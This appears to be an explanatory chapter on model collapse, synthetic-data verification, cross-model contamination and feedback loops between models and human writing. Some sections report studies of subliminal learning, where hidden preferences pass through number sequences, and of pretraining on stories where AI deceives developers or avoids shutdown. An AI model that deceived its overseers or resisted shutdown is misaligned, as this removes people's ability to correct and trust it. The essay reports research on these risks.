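Some model outputs can be selected by checking whether they are correct, for example by running code or comparing answers with a key. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) compared this with selection by perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a text higher probability. A small model was trained to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices, which a computer can easily check, and produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix through beam search. At least one candidate was correct to within 1% in 60.4% of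 cases, but the candidate with the lowest perplexity was correct in only 19.2%. The single answer the model gave without a search was correct slightly more often, in 20.2% of cases.

Feng and colleagues then trained new models on such answers, using one per matrix. A model trained on ten million unchecked examples performed worse than the first model, despite having 50 times as many examples. Keeping only correct answers nearly doubled the accuracy.

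The checker doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a fraction p of the answers are wrong, and the checker keeps right answers with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. Right answers outnumber wrong ones in the filtered data if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, which means

p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

A checker that keeps every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones therefore works at error rates of up to 80%. Feng and colleagues proved that accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% at this threshold for a simple classification problem with unlimited data, though real models change more gradually.

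Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) ran the same retraining loop with and without a check in *Escaping Collapse*. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 2B for five rounds on its own answers to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and short programming tasks (MBPP). The table shows the share of test problems the model solved.

| | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.9% | 27.4% |
| Five rounds on all its answers | 15.3% | 19.4% |
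| Five rounds on correct answers only | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| One round on human-written solutions | 36.9% | 25.8% |

On the programming problems used for training, the model's success rate on a single try stayed at 22.7% without the check, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 tries fell from 69.8% to 39.6%. This loss of variety with a steady average is much what the theory of plain samples predicts. Selection with the check made the model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. Its single-try rate rose to 62.6%, while the share solved at least once in 32 tries barely changed, at 69.0%.

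To go further, a model needs correct answers to the questions it fails. To simulate an outside source of such answers, Amin and colleagues gave a copy of the original Gemma model many more tries at those questions. Adding its answers to the training data, including some wrong ones, raised the GSM8K score to 44.6%. The additions made little difference on the MBPP test.

### Where an imperfect checker leads

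Over many rounds, a checker's own mistakes matter more. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied linear regression with a checker that accepts data points close to its own predictions. They proved that the model converges to the checker's central estimate if the amount of accepted data keeps growing. A stricter checker speeds up convergence but doesn't change where the model ends up. If the checker's estimate is 1 unit from the truth, a model that starts 3 units from the truth will improve, while one that starts half a unit away will eventually get worse. Even a model that ends up worse may improve at first, because the check removes random error before the checker's bias builds up.

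An image generator that had learned to draw digits from only 500 real examples showed a similar pattern. After 40 rounds of retraining on the 10% of its images that a checker rated most realistic, it scored 21.2 on a standard measure of distance from real images, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real examples. But the checker had also learned from those 60,000 examples, so information about them reached the generator through the checker's ratings. With weaker checkers, the improvement stopped early or reversed.

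Stricter checking can also do harm within a single round. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, analysed a regression model that generates answers with added noise and a perfect checker that accepts those within a set distance of the truth. When training updated only some of the parameters, tightening the limit lowered the error at first and then raised it, because too few answers passed. A moderate amount of noise helped because it produced some answers better than the model's best guess. With too little noise, the checker mostly accepted answers to questions the model already answered well, which taught it little. Selection also depends on variety in the theory of user choice.

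Predictability can sometimes serve as a proxy for quality when selecting training text. In another experiment by Feng and colleagues, Llama 2 wrote news summaries and then trained on the ones it gave the lowest perplexity. It improved on its original performance, whereas selection by Llama 3, a better summarizer, worked no better than choosing at random. Feng and colleagues suggest that self-selection favoured examples that were easy to learn from. The summaries also covered many articles the model hadn't trained on before, so the articles supplied new information.

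### How much information a choice adds

In *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* (2025), the essayist Gwern argues that results like these make training on old model output worthwhile. Gwern notes that a person who picks one output from 1,024 adds up to 10 bits of information that the model didn't have. Edits and comments add more, especially comments that identify mistakes. Old outputs may draw on private documents that no later developer can obtain. They can also store the results of large computations, as when a model learns chess from games played by a powerful chess program. Gwern dismisses model collapse as irrelevant to real training, because no developer throws away all real data and trains only on random samples.

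The experiments with checkers support the main point, but the dismissal of collapse is overstated. Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a model trained on a mixture with plenty of real data can stop improving if the synthetic part has a persistent flaw. Selection can create such a flaw because the information it adds reflects the chooser's preferences. If readers prefer confident answers, later models trained on their picks will learn to sound confident whether or not the answers are right.

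A choice also conveys little about any one detail. Picking one draft out of four adds at most 2 bits of information, while a page of 500 word pieces has a log loss of about 2,700 bits at a perplexity of 40, GPT-2's average for human text in the comparison above. A reader who picks the best of four drafts may have noticed the opening and the tone without checking any dates. Comments and corrections add more information, but only if the crawler keeps them with the text they refer to.

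Gwern's argument is strongest when the person or filter choosing the text has information the model lacks, such as whether a program runs, and weaker when their judgement comes partly from the model.

### When tastes follow the model

Ferbach and colleagues assume that users' preferences stay fixed, but people can come to like what they often see. In an extreme case, users would favour each output in proportion to how common it already is, which produces the same squaring rule even without a perplexity filter. If two outputs started with 51% and 49% of the text, the first would have 99% after seven rounds.

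In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) analysed a more gradual version, in which users' preferences move a fraction of the way towards the average features of the new model's output after each round. When the corpus contains only users' picks, any output with distinctive features can take over if it starts with a large enough lead in both the model's text and users' tastes. The loop then has many possible end points, and which one it reaches depends on its history, as with the bank-run forecasts that could settle at either 10% or 90%. Wei and colleagues proved that with enough real data in each round, the loop reaches the same end point from any start.

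In a test with another CIFAR-10 image generator, simulated users began with a preference for airplanes, and the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the users began with a preference for cats, cats came to dominate instead. With 90% real images in each round, all ten classes stayed close to equal with either initial preference.

These runs barely test the effect of changing tastes. Preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output per round, so the users' strong initial preference would have produced much the same result if it had never changed. The guarantee for mixed data also requires far stricter conditions than those in the experiment. Wei and colleagues' formula requires a synthetic share below one-sixth even when users barely care which image they pick, and below about one in ten billion when preferences are as sharp as those in the test.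 They acknowledge that these are worst-case limits, and the loop was stable at a synthetic share of 10%.

The choice of real data can matter as much as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four classes to keep at least 8% of the output while users favoured airplanes. An even mix of real images failed to do this when it made up half of each round's training data, but a mix weighted towards the classes at risk succeeded when it made up a third.

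## Training on other models' outputs

A web crawl for training data collects text from many models. For example, a crawl by OpenAI will include pages written with Claude. The presence of one model's outputs in another's training data is cross-model contamination. Training a model on its own samples does not change it on average, but training it on another model's samples makes it more like that model.

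### The pull of another model's text

Suppose a model q wrote the text and a model with parameters θ trains on it. Training can reduce only the part of the log loss that comes from wrong probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. The average step is therefore the learning rate times

−∇ Σ q(x) log[q(x) / p_θ(x)].

This step moves the parameters in a direction that reduces the KL divergence. The step is zero only when no small change to the parameters would bring the model closer to q.

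Suppose model A uses a certain word 90% of the time in some context and model B uses it 50% of the time. When A trains on its own text, the average step in its probability for the word is zero. On B's text, the average step is 0.5/0.9 − 0.5/0.1, or −4.4 times the learning rate, so the probability falls. If B wrote 30% of A's corpus and A wrote the rest, the average step is −1.3 times the learning rate, and at first all of it comes from B's text. Once A's probability drops below 90%, the samples A wrote earlier push it back up. If A fits the corpus fully, its probability settles at the corpus average of 78%.

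### Two models and no human text

Let A train on 70% its own text and 30% B's in every generation, while B trains on 80% its own text and 20% A's. With exact training and unlimited text,

A's next probability = 0.7A + 0.3B,
B's next probability = 0.2A + 0.8B.

| Generation | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| 1 | 78% | 58% | 20 |
| 2 | 72% | 62% | 10 |
| 3 | 69% | 64% | 5 |
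| Limit | 66% | 66% | 0 |

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the difference between the models halves with each round of training. Both models converge to 0.4 times A's starting value plus 0.6 times B's. B has more influence because A takes more text from B than B takes from A. If B trained only on its own text, both models would end at B's starting value of 50%.

Mixing makes the models more alike, but the text as a whole becomes no easier to predict. A's entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.92 bits per word, while B's falls from 1 bit to 0.92. A pool with 40% of its text from A and 60% from B would contain the word 66% of the time in every generation.

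### Which differences survive human text

Suppose both developers also add the same human text, in which the word appears 30% of the time, and divide the synthetic part of each corpus as before. At a synthetic share λ of 90%, each generation multiplies the difference between the models by 0.45 and their shared distance from human text by 0.9. After five generations, A uses the word 52% of the time and B 51%, so both still overuse it by more than 20 percentage points. Both eventually reach 30%, but they nearly agree with each other well before then, so close agreement between models is poor evidence that they write like people.

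If the developers also have private human text, however, the models can settle at different frequencies. This happens if, for example, the word appears 90% of the time in the archive held by A's developer and 50% of the time in the one held by B's.

| Synthetic share λ | A settles at | B settles at | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| 10% | 88.7% | 50.8% | 37.9 |
| 50% | 82.0% | 55.3% | 26.7 |
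| 90% | 70.4% | 63.1% | 7.3 |
| 100% | 66% | 66% | 0 |

Only differences in the human text persist. For any λ below 100%, A would settle at the same value if it had started at 10% instead of 90%.

*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) extended this kind of analysis to any number of models. It treats the models as points in a network, with an arrow from one model to another wherever the second trains on the first's output. Training on each other's output reduces differences within closely linked groups much faster than differences between groups with few links. For example, if models trained on Chinese text and models trained on English text rarely used each other's output, the two groups could stay different for a long time even as the models within each group became alike.

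They also retrained four image generators, three of which had real pictures of only two or three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The generators' outputs became more alike when the synthetic share was higher and the links between generators were denser. Generators that trained only on their own output stayed different partly because they were deteriorating in different ways, so diversity between models doesn't always mean that the models are performing well.

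### What models learn from one another

Another model's text can also contain material a model has never seen. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) gave one copy of Llama 3.2 1B a private set of science questions and another copy a private set of school mathematics problems, and trained both on the same collection of books. For 15 generations, they fine-tuned each model on a mixture of its original human text and new text generated in equal parts by the two models. The table shows how each model's log loss on human test text changed.

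| | No synthetic text | Half synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 → 2.9 | 2.8 → 2.9 | 2.8 → 3.0 |
| Mathematics model on mathematics | 1.2 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.3 | 1.2 → 1.9 |
| Science model on mathematics | 2.0 → 2.5 | 2.0 → 1.4 | 2.0 → 1.8 |
| Mathematics model on science | 3.7 → 4.2 | 3.7 → 3.0 | 3.7 → 3.0 |

When half the training text was synthetic, each model improved a great deal on the other's subject and hardly declined on its own. The synthetic text had passed information from each private dataset to the other model. The setup made this easy, because the models generated their text by completing prompts from the private datasets. On the web, a model's output may be much less closely related to the information other models lack.

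The models became more alike at the same time. The similarity of their answers to science prompts, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, rose from 0.73 to 0.88. Without synthetic text, it fell slightly, to 0.70. Some of this convergence comes from learning, since two models that can both answer a science question will tend to give the same answer. But similarity also rose on the shared books, from 0.50 to 0.64, compared with 0.59 when the models exchanged no text.

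Models' outputs can become more alike even without training. In *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral shared a pool of posts that began with 20 human posts about cryptocurrency. In each round, every model read a random half of the pool and added one sentence on the future of Bitcoin. At first, one wrote about interest rates and another about adoption by large companies such as PayPal and Tesla. After 60 rounds, all three predicted mainstream adoption driven by institutions, a growing user base and regulatory decisions, in almost the same words. A measure of the distance between their answers fell from over 20 to about 5. No parameters changed, so log loss played no part. The pool received no new human posts, and by the end the models had written nine-tenths of it.

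### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's traits from text that seems unrelated to them, which they called subliminal learning. In the basic experiment, the researchers tell a "teacher" model in its prompt that it loves owls, then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a "student" on the rest. The student starts as the same model as the teacher, without the prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, it now often names owls.

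The pull towards another model explains why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's parameters are the student's plus a small change δ, which gives the teacher a preference for owls and slightly alters the numbers it generates. When the student trains on those numbers, its average step is approximately Fδ times the learning rate, where F is the Fisher information for number sequences. The angle between Fδ and δ is never more than a right angle, so the student moves at least partly along δ unless δ has no effect on the numbers. Moving along δ tends to give the student the preference for owls too. If the student has different starting parameters, the changes that reproduce the numbers may be unrelated to that preference.

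In the basic experiment, the teacher gets its preference from a prompt rather than from a change in its parameters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that this prompt acts much like adding a fixed direction to the network's internal activity, and that the student learns to reproduce that direction. Directions from one variant of the OLMo 3 model also helped predict number sequences from another variant, though less than that variant's own directions did. Directions from an unrelated model family didn't help.

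The size of the effect depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when all its parameters could change freely, and 87% of the time when it was trained through the most restricted kind of low-rank adapter, which allows each block of parameters to change in only one direction.

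Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, concluded from similar results that LoRA adapters cause the effect. That now looks wrong, because Feng, Springer and colleagues found that unrestricted students also acquire the preference when they train on far more sequences. But Nief and colleagues also showed that the effect can be fragile. One student named the wolf 50% of the time when the test used the same opening instructions as its training, but only 13% of the time without them, close to the original 9%.

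A student model can pick up a teacher model's preference without sharing its starting point, though sharing it helps greatly. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small Pythia models and varied what teacher and student had in common. They counted the students that ended up with a stronger preference than every student in a comparison group trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

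| What teacher and student shared | Students above the whole comparison group | Median rise in probability for those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The advantage of a shared model was smaller in a second model family, and it was inconsistent when students learned directly from the teacher's probabilities. Some of the signal in the numbers comes simply from how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the Pythia teachers' sequences with random numbers that had the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained.

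These results suggest that hidden traits in web text pass only weakly between different companies' models, which usually start from different parameters. The risk is greater when a developer fine-tunes a model on text from a closely related one, as often happens with synthetic data. Ordinary prose can transfer a preference from one model family to another more easily than numbers can, but Feng, Springer and colleagues describe follow-up work in which people and models could often spot traces of the preference in the text.

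### Are models growing alike?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. The average similarity in meaning between two models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%, and some models used identical phrases. The researchers named contamination from synthetic data as one possible cause.

Part of that similarity exists only because the models were answering the same question. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs had similarity scores above 0.8 even when they expressed different ideas. The original answers scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared question probably doesn't explain all of the similarity. When the team asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river.

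*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) tested 23 models in 13 languages and found that their answers clustered more tightly than human answers in every language. Switching to another model still gave more variety than asking the same one again, with an average similarity of 0.750 between different models' answers and 0.857 between answers from the same model.

Studies disagree about how much more alike models are becoming. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, models from different companies gave increasingly similar answers, and the average distance between their answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On a broader set of questions, it fell only from 0.34 to just above 0.32. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*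 (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the passages that models and human readers marked in web documents. On the paper's scale, agreement between two models rose from 0.056 for models from 2024 to 0.178 for models from 2026. Agreement between models and readers also rose, but stopped at about the level of agreement among readers.

Some evidence suggests that models are not converging. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared releases from 2024 to 2026 in five model families, using 25 measures of content and style. The distance between models changed significantly on 21 measures and grew on 14 of them. *The One-Word Census* (2026) found that one-word answers from six major companies' models had drifted towards the consensus, but the trend was no longer significant after separating small models from large ones, and the newest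 Claude models had moved away from the consensus. Models also remain easy to tell apart. After ten questions, *CAPTA* (2026) identified with 99% accuracy which of 25 models was answering.

These findings are easier to reconcile if models increasingly express the same ideas in different words. Patel and colleagues measured overall meaning. Qiu and colleagues also found some convergence on that measure, but they found growing differences in wording and style.

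Contamination can't explain the whole pattern. Qiu and colleagues found that each model's answers had become more similar to one another on 17 of the 22 measures that changed. Mixing alone makes models more alike without making each one repetitive, and in the example above it made A's text more varied. Growing repetition suggests cautious sampling, selection or later training instead. Patel and colleagues couldn't separate contamination from other shared influences, such as overlapping human data and similar training methods.

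### Models that name the wrong maker

A model's mistakes about its own identity give a more specific clue. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models at some point named the wrong developer. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic. *STEMMA* (2026), which used prompts designed to confuse models about their identity, found that most of the false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

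A model trained on many chats in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT might well do the same. But a false name doesn't show how the text got into the training data. A developer may have crawled it by accident, bought it, or deliberately generated it with a rival's model. Human writing about famous chatbots could also make a model likely to give one of their names. Not all models make this mistake. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tried to mislead four reasoning models about their identity, but the models gave the right model family in 314 of 320 trials.

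### What one model gains from predictable text

When many models write text on the web, each can lower its loss less by making text predictable. Steering, the part of performative risk that comes from a model's effect on its data, is weak when the model writes only a small part of that data. Suppose people and all other models use a word 70% of the time, and one model writes a share s of the next corpus. The table shows which probability for that word would give the model's successor the lowest loss if the successor used it for both writing and predicting, and how much lower that loss would be than at 70%.

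| Model's share of the next corpus, s | Best probability for the word | Loss saved (nats per word) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70.2% | 0.000008 |
| 3% | 70.6% | 0.00007 |
| 10% | 72.1% | 0.0009 |
| 30% | 79.5% | 0.013 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.066 |

For small shares, the saving is roughly proportional to s², because a model with a small share can shift the corpus only slightly and it is worth overstating the word only slightly. If models write 30% of a corpus, a single model that wrote all of that 30% could save 0.013 nats per word. With ten equal models, each would have a 3% share, and its possible saving would be almost 200 times smaller.

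Rivals also benefit from the steering without its downside. At a 10% share, the steering model's successor has a loss of 0.6100 on the new corpus, down from 0.6109. A rival that stays at 70% has a loss of 0.6091 on the same corpus, so a direct comparison again favours the faithful model.

This protection is weaker if the models behave alike. If every company samples cautiously, the corpus changes as if one cautious model had written all the synthetic text. Every developer would then see lower losses on new crawls, but would have little except earlier crawls to compare them with, because there is no separate web on which models sample differently.

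If one model dominates, its share s approaches the whole synthetic share λ. Each version then strongly affects the next version's training data, so comparing the model's loss from year to year comes closer to rewarding predictable text. A dominant model also largely determines how its rivals end up writing. If A wrote 90% of the web's synthetic text and B the rest, and both developers trained only on that text, both models would use the word 86% of the time after one generation.

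Dominance by one model also removes the protection that pooling gives against random errors. When ten equally common models make independent errors, the typical error in their pooled text is about a third of the error in any one model's text. Pooling doesn't reduce errors the models share.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested how the number of models affects performance. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models. In each of ten rounds, they pooled the models' outputs, shuffled them and divided them again for training. The single model did best at first, since it had the most data, but then quickly got worse at predicting real text. Over all ten rounds, groups of four had the lowest average perplexity. Groups of 16 started badly but kept improving.

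Each model in a larger group trained on less text, so larger groups may have done better partly because their models learned from less bad data. But Hodel and West found that the amount of data couldn't fully explain the difference. They generated the synthetic text with beam search, but sampling at temperatures from 0.5 to 2 instead made little difference to which group size did best. When they replaced 10% of the synthetic text with real text in every round, the single model improved the most, and the advantage of larger groups shrank but didn't disappear.

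## When model text changes human writing and beliefs about AI

Human text can keep a series of models close to human writing only if people go on writing as they did before. Most of the theory assumes this by treating the human distribution P* as fixed. But since 2022, words that chatbots favour have become more common in writing and speech, so P* may be moving towards the models.

### Why written text is weak evidence

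Bestvater and colleagues studied web pages published since ChatGPT's release and found that em dashes were about twice as frequent in 2026 as in 2023, and that the pattern "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled in frequency. Both would have become more common even if nobody had changed how they write, because models wrote many of the newer pages.

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) tracked word use in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*. Certain style words abruptly became more common after language models appeared. From the size of the jump, they estimated that authors had used a model on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts, and on up to 40% in some groups of papers. They treat the new vocabulary as evidence of model use, not of a change in how scientists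 themselves write.

News writing shows a similar shift in many languages. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) tracked 20 words per language that models favour. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became 15.1% more common on average, while matched comparison words became 4.5% less common, although the favoured words declined in eight of the languages. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) found that students' reports had become more like model output, and suggests that some students may be imitating AI text they have read. But it also cites a survey in which two-thirds of students at large American research universities had used generative AI that year, so some of the reports may contain AI text. Politicians' texts are also unreliable evidence of changes in human writing, because over 15% of motions in the UK parliament now contain at least one AI-generated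 paragraph, according to *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026).

Words typical of AI text can also become rarer while AI use grows. Geng and Trotta (2025) found in *Human-LLM Coevolution* that "delve" became much rarer in paper abstracts soon after people identified it in early 2024 as a word ChatGPT overuses, while "significant" kept becoming more common. Some authors had probably started removing the best-known signs of AI writing from model drafts.

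### Changes in speech

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) studied word use in unscripted conversation, where people can't paste in a chatbot's text. It compared 1,326 episodes of 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology, from before and after 2022. Of 20 words that chatbots overuse, 14 became more common and six less common. The average rise, calculated with a cap on the weight of common words, was about 23%, compared with a statistically insignificant 3% for synonyms.

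The absolute change was tiny. Together, the 20 words rose from about 214 to 223 uses per million words, or 4%. The mix of speakers also changed, because the researchers balanced the number of episodes, not words. Lex Fridman's podcast supplied about 21% of the words in the earlier period and 31% in the later one.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues support the finding with a much larger study, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), whose data they have since extended to April 2026. They used a classifier to pick out 824,634 podcast episodes with spontaneous speech. They then compared each word that ChatGPT favours with a combination of words it neither favours nor avoids, weighted to match the favoured word's frequency over time before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was 44% more common in science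 and technology podcasts than this comparison predicted. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 rose. When the researchers repeated the analysis with earlier, false release dates, the rise disappeared.

"Delve" then became less common, ending 15% below the predicted level, while "boast" and "meticulous" stayed common. The decline began in mid-2024, when "delve" was becoming known as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI was releasing a newer model free of charge. Later OpenAI models also used the word less, so the decline could mean that people were avoiding the word, encountering it less often, or both.

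The clearest evidence of imitation comes from the same team's experiment, in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers secretly told the chatbot to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 players noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. Because the researchers chose the synonyms at random, neither hidden AI authorship nor earlier habits can explain the difference. The experiment didn't measure how long the effect lasts, because the test came only minutes after the game.

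The measured changes in human language concern a few dozen words, and developers still have text from before 2022. Yakura and colleagues' conclusion that human language is no longer an independent anchor for training is therefore too strong for now.

### Imitation as extra synthetic text

Suppose a model writes a share λ of the corpus, and people copy the model in a fraction γ of their word choices and otherwise follow their old habits. The model then determines a share λ + (1 − λ)γ of the corpus, so imitation has the same effect as a larger synthetic share.

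The game suggests a γ of about 0.35, the difference between 58% and 23%, though everyday imitation is probably much weaker. If a third of the corpus were synthetic, a γ of 0.35 would raise the model's effective share from 33% to 57%. After five generations, 6% of the first model's difference from human text would remain, instead of 0.4%. Successive models would still return to the way people wrote before they imitated model text.

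Imitation does more damage when developers add the same quirk to every model, for example through training on human ratings. The quirk builds up to 1.5 times its original size at an effective share of 33%, and to 2.3 times at 57%.

### When people lean towards the prediction

People may do more than copy. A model that calls one option slightly more likely could tip undecided people towards it. Hardt analyses this kind of influence with log-odds, the logarithm of an option's probability divided by the probability of the alternative. If the model's log-odds are h, people choose with log-odds s + βh, where s is their own inclination and β is how strongly they lean towards the model. Log loss is lowest when the model matches people's choices, so retraining gives

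hₜ₊₁ = s + βhₜ.

The stable point is s/(1 − β). The series converges to it from any start if β is between −1 and 1, and moves away from it if β is above 1.

Suppose people choose a word 70% of the time when the model gives it a probability of 50%, so that s = 0.85. The table shows the probability each successive model gives the word when it trains only on what people wrote while the previous model was in use.

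| Generation | β = 0.5, starting at 50% | β = 0.5, starting at 10% | β = 1.5, starting at 50% | β = 1.5, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 70% | 44% | 70% | 8% |
| 2 | 78% | 67% | 89% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 82% | 77% | 98% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 83% | 81% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| Limit | 84.5% | 84.5% | 100% | 0% |

At β = 0.5, both series settle at 84.5%, above people's initial 70%, just as the coin forecast settled beyond the coin's natural lean. At β = 1.5, a series that starts at exactly 15.5% stays there, but each generation multiplies any distance from that point, measured in log-odds, by 1.5. A series that starts above 15.5% ends with everyone using the word, and one that starts below ends with nobody using it. The corpus here contains no synthetic text, so a supply of fresh human writing doesn't prevent the runaway.

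A penalty on large predictions can stabilize retraining. Hardt proves this for squared loss, where a penalty of strength δ divides each new prediction by 1 + δ, and retraining converges if β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. Log loss needs a separate calculation, which shows that if the developer adds 0.05 times the squared log-odds to the loss, the series with β = 1.5 settle at 81% from either start. But people then use the word 95% of the time, so the penalty stabilizes retraining by making the model's prediction too low. This kind of error could matter less for a video site that only needs to rank its videos than for a language model, which has to predict actual frequencies.

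A developer could in principle measure β from three successive models, because each change in log-odds is β times the previous one. The studies of word use don't estimate β, and the reversal of "delve" suggests that it can change, perhaps from positive to negative. Hardt's analysis allows for this, and shows that if β always stays within fixed limits inside −1 and 1, two series with different starting points but the same changes converge toward each other, even if neither ever settles.

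### Several stable points

Hardt's straight-line rule has only one stable point unless β is exactly 1. There can be several stable points when people respond strongly to a model in the middle of the range but weakly near the ends, so that the response curve crosses the diagonal more than once.

Suppose writers need the date of a battle, and a model gives the right date with probability p. Five percent of writers look it up and get it right, while 15% repeat an old error whatever the model tells them. The other 80% ask the model twice and start again if the two answers differ. The next model, trained on what they all write, gives the right date with probability

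0.05 + 0.8 × p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

Accuracy in this series can settle at 81% or at 5%, depending on whether the first model starts above or below a third, unstable point at 59%. If the first model is right 65% of the time, later models improve until they reach 81%. If it is right 55% of the time, they get worse until they reach 5%, even though the first model was right more often than not.

Log loss is lower at the worse stable point, where almost everyone repeats the error. At a stable point it equals the entropy of the text, which is 0.49 nats when 81% of writers are right and 0.21 nats when 95% are wrong. A developer could detect the error by checking the date against an outside source, but not from log loss on the corpus.

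The example depends on most writers trusting the model and few checking it. If half the writers looked up the date, the bad stable point would disappear.

### Stories about AI systems

Predictions about AI can come true more directly. Pretraining teaches a model how news reports, research papers and science fiction describe the behavior of AI systems. The developer then has the model write as an AI assistant, so the assistant does what the model predicts such an assistant would do.

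*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such stories affect a model's behaviour. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. They trained one model on the ordinary text and another on text filtered by keyword to remove most discussion of AI. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

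Each of the test's 4,174 questions described a situation and offered two actions, one aligned with what the AI's developers wanted and one misaligned, such as deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and the synthetic documents covered situations like those. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any training as an assistant.

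| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to the held-out questions, while the bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over. Random answers would score 50%, so the model trained on bad examples showed no overall preference for misaligned actions.

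The filtered model gives better evidence that ordinary web text makes models behave worse, but it doesn't show that stories of evil AI are the cause. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, including neutral and favourable discussion of AI. The filtered model may also have learned less about the situations in the test.

All four models then received the same further training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action on 34% of the questions with matching documents, while the model trained on good examples did so on 9%. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may have made it easier to correct. When they added bad examples later in training,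 some of the harm survived.

Good examples also worked when they were added only at the end of pretraining. Without the special prompt, the fully trained model scored 13.2% when the documents had appeared throughout pretraining, and 15.2% when about a tenth as many had appeared only at the end. The documents lowered average performance on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

It isn't clear how far the result extends to real behaviour. Picking the better of two described actions is much easier than behaving well during a long task. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes Anthropic research in which standard alignment training fixed a model's behaviour in chats but not on agentic tasks, where it acts on its own over many steps. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and their good examples didn't prevent broad misalignment after later training on narrowly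 harmful data.

The experiment also covers only half of a loop. In a full loop, better-behaved models would lead people to write more favourably about AI, and that writing would then improve the next models. News coverage may not work that way, since an AI's misbehaviour is more newsworthy than its good behaviour. Developers can write examples of good behaviour themselves instead of waiting for them to appear on the web.

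### AI-written text as a separate kind of text

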